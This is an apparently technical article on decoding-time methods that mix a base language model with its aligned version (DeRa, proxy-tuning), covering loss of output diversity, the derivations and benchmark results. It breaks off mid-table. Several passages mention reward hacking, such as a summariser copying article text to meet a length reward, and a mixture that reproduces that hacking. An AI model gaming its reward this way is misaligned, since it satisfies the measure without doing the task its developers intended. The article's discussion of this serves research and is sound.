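# Combining a base model and its aligned version during text generation: methods, assumptions and trade-offs

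## Base models, aligned models and the loss of variety

Large language models are usually trained in two phases. In pretraining, a network learns to predict the next piece of text across trillions of words, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further to follow instructions, hold a conversation and match people's preferences. This produces an aligned model, the kind used in chat assistants. "Aligned" here refers to the training, and an aligned model is not necessarily safe. Many developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, publish both versions.

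Post-training makes answers better but also more alike. An aligned model asked ten times for a holiday destination may name the same place nine times. Some methods run both the base model and its aligned version and combine them during text generation, to recover some variety or to control other effects of post-training. The methods differ in how they combine the two models, and the choice depends on one's view of what post-training does to a model.

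### How a language model writes

A model handles text as tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks and line breaks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these logits into probabilities, which are positive and sum to one:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

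Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which the user sets. At T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Raising T flattens the distribution by shrinking the gaps between the scaled logits, and lowering T sharpens it.

Next, a decoder picks one token and appends it to the text, and the network computes new logits for the next position. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different answers. Because each step depends on the text so far, one different token near the start can lead to a completely different answer. Most software also removes unlikely tokens before sampling. A common rule, top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

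*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-service system chooses among four next tokens with logits 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The table gives each token's probability at three temperatures, with the entropy of each row added.

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate case | Ask to clarify | Deny request | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.48 |
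| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.96 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 1.24 |

Entropy, H = −Σ p(i) log p(i), measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) when four tokens split it equally. A simpler measure is the top-1 probability, the probability of the most likely token, which is 0.637 in the middle row. A low top-1 probability or a high entropy means the model is uncertain about the next token.

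### From base model to aligned model

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token training on demonstrations of good answers. Preference training follows, using pairs of answers in which one is preferred. Developers either train a reward model on these pairs and use reinforcement learning to raise the scores it gives the language model's answers, or train the language model on the pairs directly, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). Many recent recipes add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

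The open Olmo 3 family illustrates how much data each stage of training uses. Its 7-billion-parameter base model was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the "Think" version was then trained on about 2.3 million worked solutions from two teacher models and about 200,000 preference pairs, and with reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts.

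Preference training commonly holds the model close to a frozen copy of its own starting point, the reference model. Because supervised fine-tuning comes first, the reference model is often the fine-tuned model and not the base model. Comparing an aligned model with its reference model isolates preference training, while comparing it with the base model takes in everything since pretraining. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log P(y)/Q(y) over outputs y drawn from P:

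KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y)/Q(y)]

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions being compared. Pretraining minimises the divergence from the data to the model, which heavily penalises a model that gives almost no probability to something that occurs in the data. DPO's objective reverses the order. Karouzos and colleagues call this direction mode-seeking, meaning that the model can drop most of the acceptable answers with little penalty, provided that it keeps a good one. They also point to supervised fine-tuning as a simpler cause of lost variety, because a model that copies one or two teachers also copies their narrow range.

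### How much variety disappears

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a switching method called BACo, includes a small pilot experiment that illustrates the trade-off between variety and quality. The researchers sampled ten answers per prompt from Llama-3-8B and from its aligned version, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The prompts were open-ended requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They clustered answers with the same meaning and used a separate reward model to score each answer for quality.

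| Model | Mean number of meaning clusters in ten answers | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (aligned) | 2.58 | 7.62 |

Ten answers from the base model thus contain about eight different ideas, most of them badly put, and ten from the aligned model contain two or three good ones. The cluster ratio, a little over three to one, is easier to interpret than the sixfold ratio in reward, because a reward model's scale has no natural zero.

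The preprint *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) reports a similar drop on factual questions. Liu used 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and sampled ten answers per question from both the base and instruct versions of Qwen3-14B. The base version's answers formed an average of 9.26 clusters per question, and the instruct version's formed 3.58. All ten instruct answers fell into a single cluster on 28.5% of the questions, compared with 1% for the base model.

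Those figures need more caution than the Llama ones. Both Qwen models were quantized to 4 bits to run on a desktop computer, though the compression was the same for both. The larger problem is that Liu clustered answers by wording, merging two when they shared enough pairs of adjacent characters. Long answers fail this test more easily than short ones. When the limit on answer length rose from 40 tokens to 200, the instruct model's average rose from 3.02 clusters to 8.30 on a subset of 50 questions. The maximum is ten, which leaves little room for a gap in cluster counts. Grouping by sentence embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers, instead put all ten answers into one cluster for 79% of 790 questions, against 40% for character overlap. But two embedding models tried on another 7-billion-parameter model gave almost unrelated cluster counts (a correlation of 0.033 over 50 questions),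 so the size of the effect on factual questions remains unsettled.

The loss also depends on the training recipe. Two other instruct models in Liu's tests, from the Llama and Mistral families, kept 7.27 and 7.87 clusters. In the Zephyr line, which starts from a Mistral base model, the cluster count fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after supervised fine-tuning and to 8.01 after DPO. Liu names DPO as the main cause because the share of questions with a single cluster rose from 1.5% to 4.0% at that stage. On 200 questions, that is a rise from three to eight, and the cluster count fell by almost the same amount at both stages. In the Tulu 3 line, the final model had almost as many clusters as its base.

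In Olmo 3, by contrast, most of the loss came from supervised fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured semantic diversity by the distance between the answers' embeddings. Supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity in the Think version, and DPO removed another 4%. In the Instruct version, which used demonstrations from more sources, the two stages removed 38% and 23%. Both versions kept little more than a third of the original diversity. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without the other two stages, kept 93% of it but solved only 50–61% of grade-school mathematics problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think. The effective number of distinct answers among the 16 was about 3.4 for the base model and about 1.8 for the finished models.

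The Think version's stories used more varied words but were more similar in meaning. On story prompts, lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Studies that count words can therefore contradict studies that compare meanings, and a survey table in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) lists several such conflicts. One study in the table found that preference-tuned models had more semantic diversity in code because more of their programs were valid than those of base models.

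Some of the lost variety came from wrong answers. A base model that gets half its sums wrong gives many different answers, which converge when training corrects the errors. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only. On a test of verifiable formatting instructions, 83% of the drop remained, so most of it was real narrowing. On mathematics 57–64% remained, and on one of the coding tests less than 10% did. Open-ended requests, where people most want variety, have no answer key, so the two effects cannot be separated there.

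### Why a higher temperature does not bring it back

Sampling the aligned model at a higher temperature adds variety, but it also makes errors more likely because it divides every logit by the same T at every position. Many tokens are suitable when a sentence is about to name a destination, but only one is suitable after "Ha" in "Hawaii". A temperature high enough to vary the choice of destination also makes wrong tokens more likely within the name, and an answer has far more positions of the second kind. If each of 100 positions has a 1% chance of a token that ruins the answer, about 37% of answers will contain no such token. At 5%, that share falls below 1%.

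*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec et al., 2025) puts this argument in terms of precision and recall. Precision is the share of a model's output that could plausibly have come from the target distribution, and recall is the share of the target distribution that the model covers. In real language, grammar and sense rule out nearly every token at most positions, but softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so raising the temperature always shifts some probability to tokens that do not belong. In a simplified model that can be solved exactly, precision falls as temperature rises, while recall typically rises to a peak and then falls below its value at T = 1. Past that peak, the model covers less of the target distribution even though its entropy keeps rising.

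Sampling a single wrong token can spoil an arithmetic solution that the model would otherwise get right. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) took 100 problems that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved under greedy decoding and examined the positions where its preferred token was a whole number. They swapped in other tokens there and let greedy decoding finish the solution. In one problem about the cost of sports gear, the correct line says that the cleats cost 20. When 30 was put in that position, the model went on to write "30 − 20 = 10" and reached a total of 105 instead of 115.

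Excluding unlikely tokens protects the quality of the text, but a strict cut-off leaves little room for variety. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, compared such rules on 29 instruction-tuned models. At one point in a Llama-3.1-8B story, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increased the top-p candidate pool from 4 tokens to 51,845. Coding agents built on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model fixed none of 100 software bugs with top-p sampling at temperature 2. They fixed 51 with a stricter rule that keeps only tokens whose logits lie within one standard deviation of the highest. This rule keeps a median of one or two tokens per step, and when it keeps only one, temperature cannot affect the choice. Roush and colleagues measured quality but not variety.

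Two further measurements suggest that raising the temperature alone has limits. In Liu's temperature test on 50 questions, the share with only one cluster, and so no variety, fell from 62% at T = 0.3 but was still 38% at T = 1.5. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that an OLMo model had to be sampled at a temperature of about 1.9 to match the entropy of its training data, and that its text was then less plausible than that data by both measures used.

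### A pair of distributions to work with

To compare the methods, suppose the prompt is "suggest a summer trip" and only four tokens can come next. Three name a destination, and the fourth is a line break, which represents a choice of layout.

| Next token | Base model | Aligned model | Aligned model at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Maine | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Utah | 0.20 | 0.015 | 0.18 |
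| Line break | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.15 |

Both models rank the tokens in the same order, but the aligned model gives less probability to the lower-ranked ones. The entropy is 1.28 nats for the base model and 0.39 for the aligned model, and the KL divergence from aligned to base is 0.57 nats. Ten draws contain on average about 3.5 different tokens from the base distribution and about 1.8 from the aligned one.

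The last column shows how high the temperature must be to close the gap. At T = 5, Hawaii's probability falls to roughly its base-model value, although the line break's is now 1.5 times its base-model value. The same temperature applies to the rest of the answer. At a later position where the right token has a probability of 0.997 and three wrong ones have 0.001 each, it would reduce the right token's probability to 0.57.

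Running the base model alongside the aligned model provides a second distribution that changes from one position to the next, which temperature does not. Mixing combines the two models' scores or probabilities at each step and samples one token from the result. Copying a difference takes the change that post-training made to a small model's logits and adds it to the logits of a larger base model. Switching uses a rule to decide which of the two models chooses the next token or word.

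## The view that post-training reweights the whole distribution

Mixing rests on the view that post-training changes the probability of every possible answer, raising some and lowering others by different amounts. If that is right, a user can adjust the size of the change afterwards by combining the models from before and after post-training. The best-developed method of this kind is decoding-time realignment (DeRa), which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*. The strongest argument for it is that the mixing rule follows from the objective used in preference training, so under certain assumptions a mixture of two existing models equals a third model that nobody has trained.

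### From the training objective to a mixing rule

Preference training with reinforcement learning looks for the model π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is a complete answer, r(x, y) is the reward for that answer and π_ref is the reference model. β controls how strongly training penalises the model for moving away from the reference model. Training barely changes the model if β is too high, but if β is too low, the model can learn to exploit flaws in the reward, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a summariser rewarded only for length can score well by copying part of the article. Developers usually find a good β by training several models with different values, which takes a lot of compute.

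For each prompt, the objective has an exact solution:

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities of all answers sum to one. For any π, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π_β). The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its highest value, zero, when π equals π_β. The best model's probabilities are therefore the reference model's probabilities, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

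Now suppose that the developers had used the strength β/λ instead of β. The factor would be exp(r/β) raised to the power λ. Rearranging the solution above gives exp(r/β) = Z(x) · π_β/π_ref, so the ratio of the two models' probabilities can replace the reward:

π_{β/λ}(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [π_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]^λ = π_ref(y|x)^(1−λ) · π_β(y|x)^λ

This is a geometric mixture, a product of two distributions raised to powers that sum to one. A model trained at any other penalty strength is a mixture of the same two models with a different λ. A λ of 0.5 corresponds to training with twice the penalty, and a λ of 2 to training with half the penalty. The user does not need the reward function, because the ratio contains its effect.

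DeRa applies the formula to one token at a time. Taking logarithms turns the powers into weights and the product into a sum:

p = softmax[λ · aligned logits + (1 − λ) · reference logits]

Both models then take the text, including the sampled token, as input for the next position. Liu and colleagues also extend the algebra to several aligned models, each with its own weight, trained from the same reference model on different rewards.

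### Geometric mixing compared with averaging

The invented pair of distributions for "suggest a summer trip" shows what λ does, with the base model as the reference.

| Next token | Base (λ = 0) | λ = 0.5 | Aligned (λ = 1) | λ = 2 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Maine | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Utah | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.015 | 0.0005 | 0.11 |
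| Line break | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |

At λ = 0.5, each token's weight is the square root of the product of its probabilities under the two models. For Hawaii that is √(0.40 × 0.90) = 0.60. The four weights sum to 0.83, so Hawaii's normalized probability is 0.60/0.83 = 0.72. The resulting distribution has an entropy of 0.83 nats, about halfway between those of the two models.

Raising the aligned model's temperature to about 1.7 would also give Hawaii a probability of 0.72, but it would cause more errors than mixing at the later position, where the aligned model gives the one right token a probability of 0.997. Suppose the base model gives that token 0.97 and the three wrong ones 0.01 each. The higher temperature lowers the right token's probability to 0.95, while mixing lowers it to 0.99. Over 100 such positions, the chance of avoiding every wrong token is below 1% with the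 higher temperature and about 38% with mixing.

Averaging the two models' probabilities is a simpler way to combine them and leaves more variety (0.99 nats in the example), but it also keeps more of the base model's mistakes. If a wrong token has a probability of 0.20 in the base model and 0.001 in the aligned one, and one good token has the remaining probability in both, averaging gives the wrong token a probability of about 0.10. Geometric mixing reduces it to under 0.02, because multiplication gives a token a high weight only when neither model gives it a low probability.

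Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, use KL divergence to compare the geometric mixture with the average of the two models' probabilities. The geometric mixture minimises the weighted sum of divergences from itself to the two models, so it favours answers that are likely under both. The average minimises the weighted sum of divergences from the two models to itself, so it covers every answer that either might produce. Averaging whole-answer probabilities gives an expected accuracy equal to the weighted mean of the two models' accuracies, which can never exceed that of the better model. A geometric mixture can exceed it if the models share more of their right answers than of their mistakes.

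Chan and colleagues found that geometric mixing beat averaging on arithmetic, database queries and other tasks with checkable answers, although mixing gained little on multiple-choice questions. They combined instruction-tuned models with each other, or one such model under two prompts. A base model is much weaker than an instruction-tuned model on such tasks, so the gains may not carry over to combining a base model with its aligned version.

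The protection against unlikely tokens holds only for λ between 0 and 1. Above 1, the reference logits have a negative weight, so the rule divides by the reference model's probability. For example, an odd token might have a probability of 0.01 in the aligned model and 0.0001 in the reference, with one sensible token having the rest in both. At λ = 2, the odd token's share rises to about one half, and at λ = 5 the rule chooses it almost every time. A large λ can therefore fill the text with a rare token if post-training raised its probability by a large factor, for whatever reason.

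### Why mixing token by token is an approximation

The derivation assumes that probabilities are normalised over complete answers, but DeRa normalises them at each token. The two methods can give different results even when both models are exactly optimal.

Suppose that every answer has two tokens and that both models give the first tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each. After A, the two models have identical probabilities for the second token. After B, the reference model gives two possible endings probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the aligned model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. At λ = 0.5, the exact mixture gives answers starting with A a total weight of 0.5. The two answers starting with B have a weight of √(0.45 × 0.05) = 0.15 each, or 0.30 together. Dividing by the total of 0.80 gives A a probability of 0.625. The per-token rule gives A a probability of 0.5, because both models give it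 that probability and the rule does not take later tokens into account.

The error is larger at λ = 2, where the exact mixture gives A a probability of only 0.11 and the per-token rule still gives it 0.5. The answer whose probability post-training raised most begins with B. A model retrained with a weaker penalty would learn to begin with B more often because B leads to that answer, while the per-token rule can favour the answer only after B has appeared.

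Chan and colleagues measured a mismatch of this kind in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They combined its distributions for "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", which should favour people who are both, and scored 200 completions. The token-level product gave too much weight to bland endings such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". The whole-answer product had a correlation of 0.958 with GPT-2's own probabilities after a prompt asking for a physicist and author, while the token-level product's correlation was only 0.090. Two prompts about different professions may diverge more than a reference model and its aligned version do, so this result suggests that DeRa's error could be significant but is a poor estimate of its size.

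Sequential Monte Carlo can reduce the error. It generates several partial answers in parallel, weights each by how well it fits the exact mixture, and repeatedly drops those with low weights and copies those with high weights. Chan and colleagues used ten partial answers at a time, which takes correspondingly more computing.

### How closely realigned models match retrained ones

The most direct test of DeRa is to train a model at the strength β/λ and compare it with the mixture. Liu and colleagues first did this with a reward they knew exactly. They fine-tuned the text-to-text model T5-small to summarise news articles, then trained it with β = 0.1 and a reward of 0 for summaries with a length of 40 to 50 and −1 for all others. The mixtures and the retrained models earned similar rewards across the tested values of λ and had similar length distributions. In both, summary quality fell as the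 reward rose, so DeRa also reproduced the reward hacking.

The main DeRa experiment used human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers trained T5-Large, a bigger model from the same family, at β = 0.1 and applied DeRa with six values of λ from 0.5 to 10. They also trained separate models at the matching values of β, from 0.2 down to 0.01. PaLM 2, a larger Google model, compared pairs of summaries for 1,000 posts. Summaries generated with λ above 1 beat those from the original aligned model, which suggested that its penalty had been too strong, and results from the retrained models confirmed this. When the researchers repeated the experiment with DPO, the aligned model had moved too far from the base model, and DeRa correctly showed that a λ below 1 would work better.

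Liu and colleagues report good agreement even above λ = 1 in the main text, but a finer measure in an appendix gives a less favourable result. For pairs of summaries that people had ranked, they counted how often each model gave the preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token. The realigned and retrained models had similar results at small λ, but the gap widened as λ grew. They conclude that above 1 the mixture "fails to be a good approximator" of the retrained model. Both results can be true, because a judge's preferences may rise and fall together in the two sets of models even when the models' underlying probabilities differ. Finding a promising β requires only that the judge's preferences follow the same pattern.

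In the third experiment, a version of PaLM 2 had to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding anything. With λ close to 0, it added claims, such as one about the effect of student debt on people with low incomes. At λ = 2, it wrote readable prose that stuck to the arguments. At λ = 5, it copied them word for word and inserted stray characters. These were selected examples, and the reinforcement learning used only 91 prompts. Zephyr-7B's output degraded similarly at λ = 10, where a refusal contained misspelled words and words run together.

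Liu and colleagues also used Zephyr to show how DeRa can guide retraining. They varied λ from 0 to 2 and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations. The score was highest near λ = 1 but almost as high at λ = 0.5, which represents twice the original penalty. They therefore retrained Zephyr with the doubled penalty.

| Zephyr-7B version | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
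|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (supervised fine-tuning only) | – | 43.58 | 36.47 |
| Original aligned model | 7.37 | 57.45 | 12.74 |
| Retrained with twice the penalty | 7.23 | 54.72 | 30.02 |

The retrained model recovered nearly three-quarters of the mathematics score lost during preference training and kept four-fifths of the gain on TruthfulQA. The mixture that inspired the retraining may have scored higher or lower on the same tests.

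### Later tests, mostly above λ = 1

The models in those experiments are now old. Newer work has mostly tested whether extrapolating beyond the aligned model is useful. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained four base models with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, and applied DeRa at λ = 2. A language model judged the answers on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, and on MT-Bench.

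| Model | Arena-Hard win rate, λ = 1 → λ = 2 | MT-Bench first turn, λ = 1 → λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15.6% → 9.9% | 7.49 → 7.09 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.6% → 19.8% | 6.98 → 6.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.5% → 58.0% | 8.21 → 8.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.2% → 36.3% | 7.66 → 7.74 |

Both larger models improved on every benchmark in the comparison, while the two smaller ones got worse on most. The two smaller models also have identical pairs of scores on a third benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, which looks like a copying error and makes the evidence on them less secure. Zhu and colleagues did not retrain models at half the penalty, so the results show that extrapolation can help, but not that it predicts the effect of such training.

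Two studies of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks address that question more directly. In *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, Oh, Choi and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from the reference model through the current one and compared the result with checkpoints, copies of the model saved later in training. The extrapolated distribution was closer to these checkpoints than the current model was. They then used this distribution, at strengths corresponding to λ = 2 or 3 in DeRa, to weight each training example. This raised Qwen3-4B's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 46.3% to 51.8%. The finished model wrote its answers without mixing, so the gain came from better training.

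*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a gain from extrapolation during generation. Its method extrapolates linearly from the logits of two checkpoints from the same training run. It averaged 46.7% across three mathematics tests and one coding test, compared with 44.8% for a model from continued training. Both checkpoints had already been through some reinforcement learning, so the difference between them was smaller than that between a reference model and a finished chat model.

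The clearest numerical match between realigned and retrained models comes from image generation. In *DeRaDiff*, Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) adapted DeRa to diffusion models, which turn noise into an image over many steps. They trained the image generator SDXL at six penalty strengths and used one trained version to imitate others on 500 prompts. For λ between 0 and 1, the average error in PickScore, an automatic measure of how much people would like an image, was 0.00036, compared with a standard deviation of 0.0014 in the scores themselves. Image quality deteriorated above λ = 1, where the mathematical guarantee no longer applies. Results for both language and image models indicate that mixing is reliable between the base and aligned models, but that results past the aligned model vary with the model and the distance.

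### What the derivation assumes

DeRa's formula treats the aligned model as the exact solution of the training objective, but real training does not reach that solution. A network with a fixed number of parameters may not be able to represent it, and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, only approximately optimises the objective, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. If training stopped early, the ratio of the two models' probabilities reflects the path that training took as well as the reward, and λ no longer corresponds to a particular β.

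One reply is that every fine-tuned model is the exact solution for some reward. Zhu and colleagues use this result from the work that introduced DPO to justify mixing models that had only supervised fine-tuning. Defining the reward as β log(π_aligned/π_ref) makes the algebra correct for any two models that give every possible answer a probability above zero. But this reward only describes what training changed, including what it changed by accident. The reply therefore shows that the mixture is always well defined, but only comparisons with retrained models can show whether retraining on the developers' actual reward would produce it.

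The closed-form solution also requires a nonzero penalty, because it divides by β. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that at β = 0 the objective contains no reference model. A user can still combine the logits of a model trained without the penalty with those of its starting point, but the result does not correspond to another value of β.

The reference model in the mixture should also be the one used in the training penalty. Some training methods have no single fixed reference. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) describes one that keeps the model close to an interpolation between its starting point and its current state. On three datasets, this gave higher rewards with less divergence than training against a fixed starting point. Mixing a model trained this way with its starting point departs from the derivation, because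 the penalty's reference changed during training.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model can serve as the reference, and they mention the public base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B as candidates. Their comparisons with retrained models all started from a supervised fine-tuned model, however. The difference becomes clear when the change since pretraining is split into two parts:

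log(π_aligned/π_base) = log(π_aligned/π_sft) + log(π_sft/π_base)

If the supervised fine-tuned model was the reference, the first term on the right is the reward divided by β, plus a constant for each prompt. The second term is everything the model learned from demonstrations, such as answering a question instead of continuing it, and stopping when the answer is complete. Mixing with the base model scales both terms by λ, so λ = 0.5 halves the effects of both preference training and learning to hold a conversation. Changing β would affect only the first term.

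Recovering variety may require this departure from the theory. In the Think version of Olmo 3, nearly all of the loss of variety that Karouzos and colleagues measured came from supervised fine-tuning, not DPO. Mixing the finished model with its supervised fine-tuned reference follows the derivation but could recover very little variety in that model. Mixing it with the base model could recover more, but with no guarantee about the quality of the more varied answers. DeRa's experiments measured rewards, quality and accuracy, but not how much answers to the same prompt differ.

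### Control within a single model

DeRa needs two complete models in memory and roughly doubles the computation. In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) built an adjustable λ into one model. They copied its bottom layer, set the copy's output weights to zero so that it initially passed its input through unchanged, and inserted it below the original layers. They then trained only the new layer with DPO, which for Llama-3.1-8B meant about 2% of the parameters. During generation, the model runs both with and without the new layer, and DeRa's formula combines the two sets of logits. The original layers' weights are stored only once, but generation still takes nearly twice the computation.

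At λ = 1, the new layer performed about as well as full DPO. Changing λ improved some abilities and weakened others. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| λ | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench first turn | MT-Bench second turn | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3% | 7.43 | 7.01 | 82.2% |
| 0.5 | 30.5% | 8.17 | 7.53 | 77.8% |
| 1 | 45.1% | 8.21 | 6.70 | 72.7% |
| 1.5 | 50.8% | 8.48 | 5.94 | 69.0% |
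| 2 | 50.3% | 8.51 | 5.58 | 65.5% |

Answers to single requests improved, while mathematics and follow-up answers got worse. Llama-3.1-8B differed in mathematics, where its score rose from 57.0% at λ = 0 to 60.7% at λ = 1, then fell to 54.7% at λ = 2.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang attribute the weaker second turns to preference data that contained only single-turn conversations. That explanation is incomplete, because full DPO on the same data raised Qwen's second-turn score to 7.80, and DeRa at λ = 2, which uses two separate models, raised it to 8.28. The limited capacity of one added layer may be part of the cause. Users can also change λ during a conversation. The second-turn score was 7.71 with λ = 2 for the first turn and 0.3 for the second.

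*Flexible Realignment*, from an overlapping group of researchers, reuses this design but avoids the double computation. The user chooses λ in advance, trains the reference model to reproduce the mixed distribution, and then runs only the resulting model. Zhu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes long chains of reasoning, as the reference model. The aligned model was DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which other developers had trained from that model with reinforcement learning on 40,000 mathematics problems. DeepScaleR's training took 3,800 hours on A100 processors, whereas the new training took 200 steps with 16 examples each.

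| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30.0% | 19.6% | 80.2% | – |
| DeepScaleR | 37.5% | 30.4% | 85.2% | 33.86% |
| Mixture, λ = 0.5 | 38.3% | 28.8% | 83.7% | 17.42% |
| Mixture, λ = 1.5 | 41.3% | 30.8% | 85.2% | 37.48% |
| Mixture, λ = 10 | 29.6% | 25.0% | 81.6% | 50.83% |
| Mixture, λ = 2, second round | 29.2% | 25.0% | 81.4% | 54.63% |
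| Mixture, λ = 2, third round | 14.6% | 15.4% | 75.9% | 60.48% |

The paper's main result is a 54.63% reduction in tokens "without any performance degradation". That is true relative to the reference model, within the noise of the test. Relative to DeepScaleR, accuracy fell on all three tests, so shortening the outputs further lost much of the accuracy that reinforcement learning had added. The run at λ = 1.5 supports the method better, because it used slightly fewer tokens than DeepScaleR and matched or exceeded its accuracy.

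Mixing may not account for the whole reduction. In the second round, Zhu and colleagues mixed the reference model with the output of the first round, again at λ = 2. If each round had reproduced its target exactly, the two together would equal one round at λ = 4. Yet the second round shortened answers more than a single round at λ = 10. Further training may itself have encouraged shorter reasoning, because the training solutions were 4,000 to 8,000 tokens long, while the reference model averaged about 12,000 on the AIME problems. The comparison doesn't include a run at λ = 1, which would help to separate the effect of training from that of mixing.

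In the added-layer version, λ can also be negative. Zhu and colleagues trained the layer on short solutions, so that λ = 0 gave a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's usual long reasoning and λ = 1 gave brief answers. Setting λ slightly below zero pushed the model away from brevity and raised its average accuracy on the same three tests by nearly 4% over the original model.

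## The view that post-training adds a difference that can be copied between model sizes

A base model can be mixed with its aligned version only if that version exists, and post-training a very large model is expensive. The difference between a small base model and its aligned version can be applied to the large base model instead. This avoids the expense, and it makes sense if post-training changes models of different sizes in roughly the same way.

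Two groups developed the method at about the same time. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, called it emulated fine-tuning and used it mainly to study what each stage of training contributes. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, called it proxy-tuning and tested it as a substitute for post-training that takes less training compute.

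### The formula and its origins

Both methods use the same rule:

p = softmax[large base logits + α · (small aligned logits − small base logits)]

α sets the strength of the change, and both groups used α = 1 in their main experiments. Log-probabilities work as well as logits, because the two differ only by a constant at each position, which softmax cancels.

If the small and large models are the same, the rule becomes α · aligned logits + (1 − α) · base logits, which is the mixing rule that Liu, Guo and colleagues derived for DeRa, with α in place of λ. Setting α = 1 in DeRa gives exactly the aligned model, but with two model sizes it gives only an estimate of what a large aligned model would do.

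The formula comes from *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021), which used it to make text less toxic and to control its sentiment. *DExperts* adds the logits of an "expert" trained on desirable text and subtracts those of an "anti-expert" trained on undesirable text. Small experts could steer much larger models, including GPT-3. In proxy-tuning, the small aligned model is the expert and the small base model is the anti-expert.

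Contrastive decoding uses a similar subtraction for a different purpose and doesn't need a post-trained model. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) subtracts the log-probabilities of a small base model from those of a large one, for example OPT-125M from OPT-13B. This is meant to improve open-ended text, because a model repeats itself when it always chooses the most probable continuation. Tokens that both models favour, such as generic or repetitive words, lose their advantage, and a separate rule excludes implausible tokens.

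At α = 1, the proxy-tuning formula can also be written as small aligned + (large base − small base), which adds the benefit of larger pretraining to a small aligned model. A fair test should therefore compare the result with both the small aligned model and the large base model.

### One step with three tokens

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and only three tokens can come next. A line break means the model does not answer. The table uses invented numbers to show two possible outcomes of post-training the small model.

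| Next token | Large base | Small base | Small aligned, case 1 | Combined, case 1 | Small aligned, case 2 | Combined, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Sydney | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
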